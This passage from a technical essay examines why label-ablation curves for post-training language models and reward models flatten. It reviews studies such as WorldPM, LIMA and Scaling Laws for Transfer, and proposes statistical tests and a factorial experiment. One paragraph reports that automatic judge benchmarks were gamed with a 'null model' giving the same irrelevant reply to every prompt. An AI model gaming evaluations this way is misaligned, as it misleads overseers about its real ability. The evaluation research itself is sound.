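The most extreme swap is between a pretrained model and one with random weights. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used it to express the value of pretraining as an amount of data. They fine-tuned language models on code in the programming language Python, then worked out how much additional Python a model trained from scratch would need to predict code equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred, *D_T*, and found that when Python data was scarce it followed

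$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha} N^{\beta}.$$

Here *D_F* is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and *N* is the number of parameters. For models pretrained on ordinary text, *k* was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. With 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a *D_T* of about 142 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. The researchers estimated about 1,000 times for this case by reading it directly from the training results.

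The formula also shows how pretraining flattens a curve. Without pretraining, ten times as much Python is ten times as much data. For the pretrained model, going from 300,000 to 3 million characters raises the total effective data by only about 53 per cent, if the formula still holds at that size. For models pretrained on a mixture of text and code in other languages, *k* was 210,000 and α was 0.096, so the same increase adds only about 25 per cent. The target is Python in all three cases, and the curve becomes flatter as the pretraining data gets closer to Python.

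These units are characters of code, not human labels, and Hernandez and colleagues caution that the formula may not apply to supervised or reinforcement learning. An equivalent measure for preferences would be the number of preference pairs that a reward model without pretraining needs to match a pretrained one trained on 500 pairs. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) instead models prediction error as a function of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples, which would give a separate curve for each amount of pretraining.

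Pretraining can also reduce the value of new data. When Python data was plentiful, small pretrained models did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and suggest that the pretrained weights were a bad starting point that the models could not fully recover from.

### One dataset, three curves

Label-ablation curves for several pretrained models can have quite different shapes. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, trained six models that answer questions about images, using DPO with 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 preference pairs. No person labelled these pairs. GPT-4o took correct answers and introduced errors, for instance by changing four planes to six, and the original counted as the preferred answer. These are the scores of three of the models on a test of open-ended questions, where GPT-4 acted as the judge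 and scores can exceed 100:

| Starting model | No pairs | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64.8 | 69.9 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2VL-2B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 101.4 | 100.6 | 100.8 | 101.5 |

LLaVA made 84 per cent of its total gain with the first 10,000 pairs, while Qwen2VL-2B made only 22 per cent. Qwen2.5VL-7B ended almost where it started. A researcher who tested only LLaVA would conclude that returns diminish after a few thousand pairs, and one who tested only Qwen2.5VL-7B might conclude that the pairs were useless.

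Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the slower gains of the Qwen models to their stronger pretraining, which may take more data to shift. The correct answers also came from LLaVA's own fine-tuning data, so familiarity could have helped LLaVA. But fine-tuning it on the correct answers alone lowered its score slightly, to 64.0, so the gain came from the contrast with the wrong answers. Qwen2.5VL-7B's flat curve could mean that the model had already learned what the pairs taught or that the test left little room for improvement. On a different test, of counting and spatial reasoning, its score rose slightly with each increase in data, from 80.1 to 81.1.

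### When different models agree

If the curves differ between models, the objective's simplicity cannot fully explain them. Similar curves are harder to interpret. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen models all learned an objective from 500 pairs, the objective might be simple, or all three might have already learned it from the same web pages during pretraining. Either explanation could also account for the scores of 90 to 95 per cent on the "Chat" questions.

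Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so researchers have to estimate how much of it different models share. Ahrabian and colleagues measured the probabilities that several models assigned to a million documents from public collections, then compared the results. Three generations of Qwen were the most alike, which suggests that they shared much of their data. Testing a target on all three would therefore give much less independent evidence than testing it on three separate models normally would. Even models from different companies probably learned from many of the same public websites, books and code.

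Researchers can deal with shared data by removing the relevant text and pretraining again. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, the share of unacceptable choices before post-training fell from 45 to 31 per cent. A researcher could filter out text about another target and then count how many labels the model needs to learn it. This would take a lot of computing, since each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 hours.

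## Tests that cannot register the effect of more labels

A researcher can also keep the model, the labels and the training fixed and change only the test. If performance rises on one test and stays flat on another, the flat curve cannot mean that the model has stopped learning from its labels. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *WorldPM*, where they trained reward models on up to 15 million preference pairs and measured them on 12 test sets throughout training.

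The pairs came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Each pair is two replies to one question, and the preferred reply is the one with the higher score (upvotes minus downvotes). The starting points were Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Training took one pass through the data for each model, so the points on its curve are snapshots of one run. More labels therefore also meant more updates, but this affects all 12 tests equally.

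The measure was the Bradley-Terry loss on the test pairs, where lower is better:

| Type of test | What makes one answer better | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | The other contains a planted error, or is off-topic or incomplete | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | It is correct | No improvement | Mixed | Loss falls |
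| Subjective (3 sets) | People or GPT-4 prefer it | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

On the adversarial tests, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data lowered it by about the same percentage. On the objective tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly at judging instruction-following and one kind of coding problem, but got worse on some harder sets. The subjective labels came from GPT-4, trained annotators (the HelpSteer2 dataset), and users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers.

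The model was still getting better at recognising factual errors, but a laboratory that used only the subjective tests would see a flat curve and might conclude that most of the 15 million pairs were redundant.

### Style or a different target

Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains much of the flatness. They found that the models relied heavily on length at first. On forum pairs where voters preferred the longer reply, accuracy was 82 per cent very early in training and stayed about the same. Where voters preferred the shorter reply, accuracy began at 57 per cent and kept rising. Later training therefore mostly improved accuracy where length was misleading. If the people who labelled a test simply like long answers, that improvement can lower a model's score.

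To adjust for this, the researchers predicted each test label from

$$R = \alpha D + \sum_k \beta_k Z_k.$$

*D* is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers. The *Z_k* are differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. The weights α and β_k are fitted to the test labels, so every reward model gets the same help in predicting preferences about style.

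The adjustment made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with training. With the adjustment, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the Chatbot Arena labels, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. But the curves did not improve with more pairs even after the adjustment, which the researchers call "an open question". The adjustment changed little on the HelpSteer2 labels, where the curve had not improved either. Length and formatting therefore can't be the whole explanation.

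Overconfidence can also make the loss rise. Suppose a reward model ranks 65 per cent of pairs correctly. If its two scores differ by one point in every pair, the average loss is 0.66. If they differ by three points, the loss is 1.10, although the accuracy is the same. Fitting α rescales the score differences and largely removes this effect, so overconfidence is unlikely to explain why the adjusted curves stayed flat.

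More plausibly, forum voters and the people who labelled the tests wanted different things. Most StackExchange content concerns programming and mathematics, where voters mainly reward a working solution, while someone using a chatbot may want a story or some encouragement. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 forum pairs agreed with Chatbot Arena users on 62.8 per cent of comparisons. The same starting model reached 65.5 per cent when trained on about 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a general preference dataset. The gap is small and the training schedules differed, but the result suggests that the test could register improvements that the forum pairs did not produce.

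The two targets still overlap. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, its agreement with Chatbot Arena users was 62.2 per cent without the forum training and 65.5 per cent with it. The model had apparently learned something useful about these users' preferences from the forum pairs, but this showed only after some training on more relevant pairs. With 800,000 RLHFlow pairs, the advantage shrank to less than one percentage point.

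Even on two similar tests, scores can level off at very different numbers of labels. Wang and colleagues had a chatbot write 256 answers to each prompt and used snapshots of the reward model to pick the best. They scored the chosen answers with AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, two benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. For the largest reward model, the AlpacaEval score peaked at 600,000 pairs, while the Arena Hard score kept improving until 10 million.

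The judges' instructions may partly explain the difference between the benchmarks. Arena Hard's judge is told to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, whereas AlpacaEval's is told to pick the output that is best "from a human perspective". The reward models chose shorter answers as training continued. The benchmarks also use different prompts, which may account for some of the difference. Melikidze and colleagues had found that fine-tuning and reward modelling can level off at different numbers of labels, but here only the benchmark changed, not the reward model or how it was used.

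### One thousand examples

The best-known claim that a language model needs few examples comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference pairs or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from forums and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts, and judged them at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 per cent.

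Zhou and colleagues take these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that training after pretraining mostly sets the style of a model's answers. They argue that if this is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a pretrained model.

LIMA also varied the number of examples by training a 7-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of filtered StackExchange data. ChatGPT graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. The score levelled off even though the data grew up to 16-fold.

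A model trained on 2,000 filtered examples scored half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones, so the quantity curve cannot be flat simply because the test gives every model the same grade. But the test used single prompts and could not measure how well a model carries on a conversation. Adding 30 example dialogues to the 1,000 demonstrations raised the share of excellent replies in ten live conversations from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

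Zhou and colleagues see this jump as further evidence that the ability came from pretraining, which is reasonable given only 30 dialogues. The jump also shows that a small addition to the data can greatly affect something the main test doesn't measure.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tests with objectively correct answers or checkable instructions. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following or questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy *P* roughly followed a power law in the number of examples *D*:

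$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If *b* were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The relation can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. Every training run made three passes through its data, so runs on larger sets also made more updates, and some of the improvement may come from longer training.

Raghavendra and colleagues then compared the two kinds of test directly. They trained one Llama-3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task. GPT-4o judged which model's answers were better, using the prompt from the LIMA study:

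| Test | Measure | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School mathematics | Preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | Correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions | Preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the model that got three times as many answers right lost almost every comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the judge preferring chatbot-style answers. But on the multi-step questions, the judge's preferences agreed with accuracy.

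They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training sets grew to full size, which was 7,500 examples for mathematics. A curve for formatting would therefore be flat after about 100 examples, even though the same series of models was still getting more answers right.

### The hypothesis in 2026

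The two studies are partly about different objectives. Learning to answer like an assistant may take few examples even if improving at mathematics takes many. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They trained a pretrained Llama 2 model to imitate the official chat version, changing only the last layer, which turns the model's internal activity into probabilities for the next word. This recovered all of the chat version's improvement on tests of safety and toxicity, but on average only 58 per cent of its improvement in mathematics and 78 per cent in truthfulness.

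Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that useful knowledge need not be accessible through the last layer alone, and that this method produces neither short programs nor high scores. In response to the finding that performance keeps rising with more data, they point out that their definition, based on conditional task complexity, always refers to a particular score. A short program may be enough for a good score even if a slightly better one takes far more information. On this reading, the claim that a few labels are enough is incomplete without a stated score.

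In 2026, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* still called the hypothesis a "dominant perspective" on what fine-tuning does. But Hassid, Adi and Schwartz argue in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) that modern post-training depends less on pretraining than many researchers believe. They fine-tuned randomly initialised models on about 3.2 million mathematics questions with answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 74.4 per cent on MATH-500. A pretrained model of the same size scored 90.1 per cent after the same fine-tuning and at most 8.7 per cent without it.

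Vergara-Browne and colleagues had found that a randomly initialised model reached only 1.1 per cent on school mathematics, but they used a much smaller training set. Both results can hold if pretraining greatly reduces the number of examples a model needs and a large enough set of examples can replace much of pretraining. Hassid and colleagues therefore weaken the claim that a model can get its capabilities only from pretraining, but they do not show that 1,000 examples would be enough without it.

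Even if extra labels changed only a model's style, they could still be worth buying. Lambert considers style the most compelling way to understand what RLHF changes, and argues that presentation style affects how people learn information.

### Answers that sound right

People can make the same mistake as GPT-4o. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better. The ratings levelled off quickly as the researchers added more imitation data.

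On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, these models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The researchers also trained models on about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. These are the scores on Natural Questions:

| Training data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
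|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions similar to the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The factual test could register learning, since scores rose when the training data covered similar questions. The crowd workers' ratings were high and flat because the models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. After training on 20 million tokens of imitation data, the 13-billion-parameter model used an authoritative tone in 99 per cent of its answers, up from 57 per cent before. One imitation answer about reinforcement learning had an introduction, a list and a summary much like ChatGPT's, but was completely inaccurate.

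Gudibande and colleagues removed coding questions from the human evaluation because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. This was sensible, but it also removed prompts that might have made the gap between the models obvious. The trend was just as flat when GPT-4 replaced the crowd workers.

A difference between two answers can matter to users even if raters can't detect it. A crowd worker who spends a minute comparing two answers about boiler repair may never notice that one is wrong, but a user who follows the wrong instructions will find out later. An undetected difference between two equally pleasant birthday greetings may not matter to users.

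Automatic judges can fail much more badly when someone tries to deceive them. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, obtained top-ranked scores on three popular benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0, with a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a reply, but a high score from one of these judges does not guarantee that a model answered the question.

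### How small a difference a test can detect

A test may measure the right thing and still have too few questions. Suppose two systems each answer about 70 per cent of questions correctly, and each takes its own random set of 500. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, which is about ±5.7 points. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 16,000.

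Giving both systems the same questions usually helps a great deal. Some questions are hard for both systems and some are easy for both, and these reveal nothing about which system is better. Only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Let *u* be the share of questions that only the first system gets right, and *v* the share that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is *u* − *v*, and its standard error with *n* questions is

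$$\sqrt{\frac{u + v - (u - v)^2}{n}}.$$

Two versions of the same chatbot often succeed and fail on the same questions. If only one of them is right on 10 per cent of the questions, the interval with 500 questions is about ±2.8 points. This table applies the same calculations to the sizes of some tests already described, treating each question as simply right or wrong:

| Number of questions | A test of this size | Different questions, 95% interval | Same questions, 95% interval |
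|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Multi-step questions (Raghavendra and colleagues) | ±12.7 points | ±6.2 points |
| 255 | Crowd ratings (Gudibande and colleagues) | ±8.0 | ±3.9 |
| 300 | LIMA's test prompts | ±7.3 | ±3.6 |
| 500 | Arena-Hard-Auto | ±5.7 | ±2.8 |
| 805 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ±4.5 | ±2.2 |
| 16,000 | – | ±1.0 | ±0.5 |

Several of these tests use preferences or grades, so their actual intervals would differ. Grading five answers to each of 300 prompts, as in the LIMA study, also gives less information than grading one answer to each of 1,500 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

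### No significant difference

The invented chatbot scored 69 with 500 preference pairs and 71 with 50,000. Suppose these scores are the percentages of the same 500 questions that each version answered correctly, and that on 10 per cent of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. The 95 per cent interval for the improvement then runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 points. Because the interval includes zero, a researcher would report no significant difference, but the data are as compatible with an improvement of four points as with no improvement.

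A test's power is the probability that it will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. If the true improvement is two points, this test has a power of about 29 per cent, so it would miss the improvement about seven times in ten. Raising the power to 80 per cent would take about 1,950 questions.

To show that two systems perform about equally, the researcher needs an equivalence test. This reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the systems differ by a meaningful amount:

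1. Before seeing the scores, choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would make no practical difference. Suppose it is two points.
2. Test whether the data rule out an improvement of two points or more, and separately whether they rule out a decline of two points or more. Each test allows a 5 per cent chance of error.
3. Conclude that the systems are equivalent only if the data rule out both. This happens when the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −2 and 2.

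If the measured difference is 0.2 points on 500 shared questions, the 90 per cent interval runs from about −2.1 to 2.5, which is too wide to establish equivalence within the chosen margin. With 2,000 questions and the same measured difference, the interval narrows to about −1.0 to 1.4, and the systems count as equivalent.

A laboratory that wants to buy fewer labels may only care whether the resulting chatbot is worse. It can then use just one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test, to check whether the data rule out a loss of two points or more.

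Researchers have to set the margin before they see the scores, because afterwards they can always find one that is wide enough. The margin should also reflect how the score relates to the target. If 30 per cent of the test's labels are wrong at random, a two-point difference in the score corresponds to a five-point difference in how often the system follows the target. A laboratory that would tolerate a loss of only two points in how often the system follows the target therefore needs a margin of 0.8 points on that test.

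All these intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, for two particular trained models. Retraining the models with new seeds would give different scores. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, this variation alone gives the difference between two single runs an interval of about ±4.2 points, however many questions the test has. Averaging five runs at each number of labels would reduce this to about ±2 points. An experimenter with only one run at each number of labels may therefore gain more from adding runs than from adding questions.

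### Scores with no room to improve

A test cannot register improvements once every system scores near the maximum. On the "Chat" part of RewardBench, Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned reward models scored between 96 and 99 per cent, with or without the 15 million forum pairs. If a few of the test's labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model would score no higher than that.

The same study shows how a test's ceiling can hide the effect of more labels. Wang and colleagues trained chatbots against two reward models, one that had started with the forum pairs and one that had not. The forum pairs raised the chatbot's score from 90.9 to 91.0 on AlpacaEval, from 91.1 to 93.1 on Arena Hard, and from 56.6 to 64.5 on the researchers' own coding test. AlpacaEval had little room left to show an improvement, but the coding test covers a different skill, so the ceiling may not explain the entire contrast.

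Tests of harmful behaviour have the same problem at the other end of the scale. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the official chat model and the version with only a new last layer both had a toxicity score of zero and the best possible score for harmlessness. The researchers conclude that superficial changes are enough for safety. But the two models might behave differently on harder prompts, such as requests that hide their purpose, and these tests could not show that difference.

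Replacing old benchmarks helps only for a while. Hassid and colleagues observe that new ones often saturate within a year or so, partly because developers collect training data that resembles them. A saturated benchmark shows that current models can do its tasks, but a label-ablation curve needs questions that the best-trained model still sometimes gets wrong.

### Rare failures in an average

An average can also stay flat because the labels improve behaviour that few test questions cover. The pharmacy chatbot, for example, should refer every question about a child's dose to a pharmacist. If one test question in 200 is of this kind, and extra labels reduce the chatbot's error rate on them from 40 to 5 per cent, the overall score rises by less than 0.2 points, which even a test of 16,000 questions might not detect. A separate test of 100 questions about children's doses would show a 35-point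 improvement, with an interval of about ±10 points.

Only 30 of the 300 LIMA test prompts were potentially sensitive, and the model gave unsafe replies to six of them. In one, the user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to make it sleep, and the model recommended an antihistamine and explained the dose. Making all six safe would raise the share of acceptable answers across the whole test by only two percentage points.

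Chen and colleagues found a more worrying pattern when they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the LIMA examples. Its truthfulness score rose from 0.34 to 0.42 and its mathematics score from 0.037 to 0.058. But its responses to harmful requests became more harmful, which a test of ordinary helpfulness would not have shown. Their average harm score rose from 3.84 to 4.63 (lower is better), compared with 1.00 for the official chat model.

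One kind of failure can also become rarer while another becomes more common. In later training, the WorldPM reward models remained good at recognising harmful content but got worse at handling requests that only sound harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. A safety score that averages the two could stay level while the model became more likely to penalise harmless answers.

A chatbot can get a perfect score on a small test and still fail often in use. If it passes all 300 randomly chosen prompts, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 per cent, because a system that fails that often still has a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Over a million conversations, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 10,000 failures. Two chatbots trained on very different numbers of labels could both pass the test even if one fails a hundred times as often.

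## An experiment that separates the explanations

Most of the studies so far changed one or two things at a time, such as the reward, the pretrained model or the test. Each change can rule out one explanation of a flat label-ablation curve, but usually leaves another possible. A factorial design, in which the experimenter varies several things and runs them in combination, can test the explanations against one another. For a label-ablation curve, five things need to vary:

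- The number of labels, including zero. A zero-label run keeps the training procedure but uses a trivial reward, such as a coin toss.
- The pretrained model. One is the model the laboratory wants to use, and the other is a weaker model or an early checkpoint of the same one.
- The target. Besides the natural target, the model learns an arbitrary rule and, separately, the natural target reversed.
- The training data, with and without examples of the wanted behaviour.
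- The test. Each trained system takes the ordinary benchmark, a fresh set of similar questions, and an adversarial set on which an easy shortcut, such as writing more, gives the wrong result.

Four nonzero label counts, two models, three targets and two versions of the data make 48 combinations. Training with zero labels adds only four more, because without labels the choice of target doesn't affect training. With five seeds for each combination, the experiment needs 260 training runs. The tests require no additional runs, since all three tests can be applied to every trained system.

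The extra targets need no new human labels. A program can apply the arbitrary rule, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses a preference pair. With more than two categories, a label has no single opposite, so *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) rotates the labels, changing "entailment" to "neutral", "neutral" to "contradiction", and "contradiction" to "entailment".

Reversing preferences takes more care because two answers can differ in several ways. If a person chose an answer that was both shorter and politer, the reversed label could favour length, rudeness or both. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check for this. The researchers showed a reward model example preferences and reversed some of them. They kept a reversed set only if the dataset's own rules then implied the opposite preference for the new pair.

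Scores on different targets are hard to compare, so the experimenter also needs a common measure. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) fixes the loss and counts the examples needed to reach it, which means reading the curve horizontally. Here the experimenter could count the labels needed for the system to follow its target on 85 per cent of new inputs.

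### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected result for each explanation if that explanation alone accounts for the flatness. "Few" means about the number of labels at which the original curve levels off.

| Change | Simple target | Pretraining leakage | Data prior | Insensitive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero labels | Low score | Usually a high score | High score | Same score as with labels |
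| Arbitrary rule of the same length | Few labels needed | Many needed | Many needed | No prediction, as the rule has its own test |
| Reversed labels | Few needed | More needed | More needed, or failure | Same score on the ordinary test |
| Early checkpoint | Few needed | Many needed | Few needed | Same score |
| Examples of the behaviour removed | Few needed | Few needed | Many needed | Same score |
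| Fresh or adversarial test | Still flat | Still flat, or a lower score if the model had memorised the old questions | Still flat | A slope may appear |
| Deliberately degraded system | Lower score | Lower score | Lower score | Same score |

Every capable learner should need few labels to learn a simple target or any other equally short rule. A learner's score before training may not show whether it is capable. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5 per cent on arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best from the other reached 55 per cent. Training the early checkpoint on the arbitrary rule as well shows whether it can learn from labels at all.

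A low zero-label score does not rule out pretraining leakage. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model with an unused ability can start from the same score as a model without it. The model may know the concept but need a label or two to select it, as it would have with the poems about the sun. In that case only the arbitrary rule reveals the leakage, because the model needs many more labels to learn that rule than to learn the natural target.

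To decide whether a data prior explains good behaviour, an experiment needs to change both the reward and the recordings. The degradation percentage measures the effect of replacing the reward with a trivial one, such as a coin toss. If good behaviour survives that change but disappears with different recordings, it must have depended on the recordings.

### What reversed labels can show

Reversed labels are harder to interpret than arbitrary ones. A model that represents "helpful" can also represent "unhelpful", so pretraining may greatly speed up its learning of the reversed target. Slow learning is more informative, because it suggests the model was biased towards the original direction before training on any labels.

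Experiments with examples in the prompt found such resistance. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels for financial text than to adopt a persona. The learning method also matters. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models judged whether a series of steps leads back to the start. With "yes" and "no" swapped, models that learned from the prompt alone did very badly, while fine-tuned models did much better. An experimenter should therefore use the same learning method for both directions.

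Reversing the labels can also show that a model with a flat curve is able to learn from them. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes two small models, Zamba2 and Mamba2, that gained little from correctly labelled examples. Both improved when the labels were reversed, and they improved more with more examples.

The reversal needs a control. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes teaching models to name two kinds of disturbance to their internal activity, using the correct names, synonyms and arbitrary names such as X and Y, and then swapping each pair. Higher accuracy with the correct names than with the swapped ones suggests a prior towards the right answer. But neither way of assigning X and Y is correct, so a gap in accuracy between the two must have another cause. The experiments gave evidence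 of a real prior in Qwen models, but the results for Gemma4-31B and Mistral-Small-24B were harder to interpret because a similar gap could appear with the arbitrary names.

### Which runs to do first

A laboratory with a small budget can compare just two label counts, the smallest and the largest that gave similar scores on its original curve. It can then work through the design in order of cost:

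1. Make the best system break the target in a known share of its answers, and score it on the ordinary test. This takes no training. If the score hardly moves, the laboratory should find a better test before doing anything else.
2. Train with zero labels and a trivial reward, and test on fresh questions.
3. Train on an arbitrary rule at both label counts.
4. Train on reversed labels at both counts.
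5. Remove examples of the wanted behaviour from the training data and repeat both natural-target runs.
6. Train an early checkpoint on the natural target and on the arbitrary rule, at both counts.

With three seeds each, the list takes 33 new training runs instead of 260. For a robot that learns from recordings, step 5 should come right after step 2, because a data prior is more likely in that case. The early checkpoint comes last because many developers don't release one, and substituting a weaker model from another family would change more than the pretraining.

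The short list mostly changes one thing at a time, so it can miss sources of information that substitute for each other. The strong model may do well without the examples because it learned the behaviour in pretraining, and the early checkpoint may do well with the examples because it can learn the behaviour from them. If steps 5 and 6 both leave the curve flat, the laboratory should train the early checkpoint without the examples before ruling out either source.

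### An invented example

Suppose the laboratory with the invented chatbot runs the short list. Its published scores were 69 with 500 preference pairs and 71 with 50,000. The table shows two sets of results it could get, and all numbers are invented. Where a cell has three scores, they are for 0, 500 and 50,000 labels. After the first two rows, each score is the percentage of answers that follow that run's target in a careful adversarial test.

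| Run | Simple target | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 30 / 69 / 71 | 68 / 69 / 71 |
| Ordinary test, best system degraded on 20% of answers | 61 | 69 |
| Natural target, careful test | 10 / 88 / 92 | 60 / 72 / 92 |
| Arbitrary rule | 2 / 87 / 92 | 2 / 12 / 92 |
| Reversed labels (500 and 50,000 only) | 86 / 91 | 30 / 85 |
| Early checkpoint, natural target | 8 / 85 / 90 | 8 / 20 / 84 |
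| Early checkpoint, arbitrary rule | 2 / 85 / 90 | 2 / 10 / 88 |
| Examples of the behaviour removed | 10 / 87 / 92 | 59 / 71 / 91 |

In the simple case, the degraded system loses 10 points on the ordinary test, which shows that the test can detect degradation. The zero-label score is low, and 500 labels are enough to reach 85 per cent in all the other runs, including those with the early checkpoint and the arbitrary rule, which pretraining could not have supplied. The laboratory can conclude that the target is simple and expect few labels to be enough for other capable models too.

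In the mixed case, the degraded system scores 69, the same as the system trained on 500 pairs. Breaking the target in another 20 per cent of the answers lowers the score by only two points, so the ordinary test shows a tenth of any change. The careful test shows that the extra 49,500 pairs raised the chatbot's success from 72 to 92 per cent on the natural target and from 12 to 92 per cent on the arbitrary rule. The early checkpoint also gains much on the natural target, and removing the examples changes the scores by only one point, which would fall within a two-point equivalence margin. Pretraining therefore gave the chatbot a head start, and the ordinary test did not detect most of what remained to be learned.

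Judging by the arbitrary rule, the extra labels add 80 points without a head start. Pretraining reduces this gain by a factor of 4, to 20 points, and the test reduces it by a further factor of 10, to the two points in the published curve. Because the effects multiply, these factors are the same in either order. Splitting the 78-point reduction between the two causes would be misleading, because the split depends on which is applied first. If pretraining is first, it accounts for 60 points and the test for 18, but if the test is first, it accounts for 72 and pretraining for only 6.

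### Control tasks in probing research

Researchers studying the internal activity of language models faced a similar problem in the 2010s. They trained probes to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from that activity, and many probes were very accurate. This accuracy could mean either that the language model already encoded parts of speech or that the probe had learned them from its own training labels.

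Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing each probe's accuracy with its accuracy on an arbitrary target. For the part-of-speech task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained language model:

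| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words. In a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a network with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3 per cent, compared with 93.0 per cent on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7.

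Hewitt and Liang also tested a linear probe on a version of ELMo whose context-reading layers were untrained. It reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.6 per cent on the second layer of the trained model. Accuracy alone therefore showed almost no benefit from training those layers, but selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained version and 31.4 on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained model.

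They also cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then 400. For parts of speech, this increased selectivity with little loss of accuracy, so the real task needed fewer examples than the random one. But the random target is a list with a separate entry for every word, which is far longer than a few regularities of grammar. The real task might have needed fewer labels because ELMo had already learned it or because it was simpler. A control for label ablation therefore has to match the length of the rule as well as the set of possible answers.

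#### Criticism of selectivity

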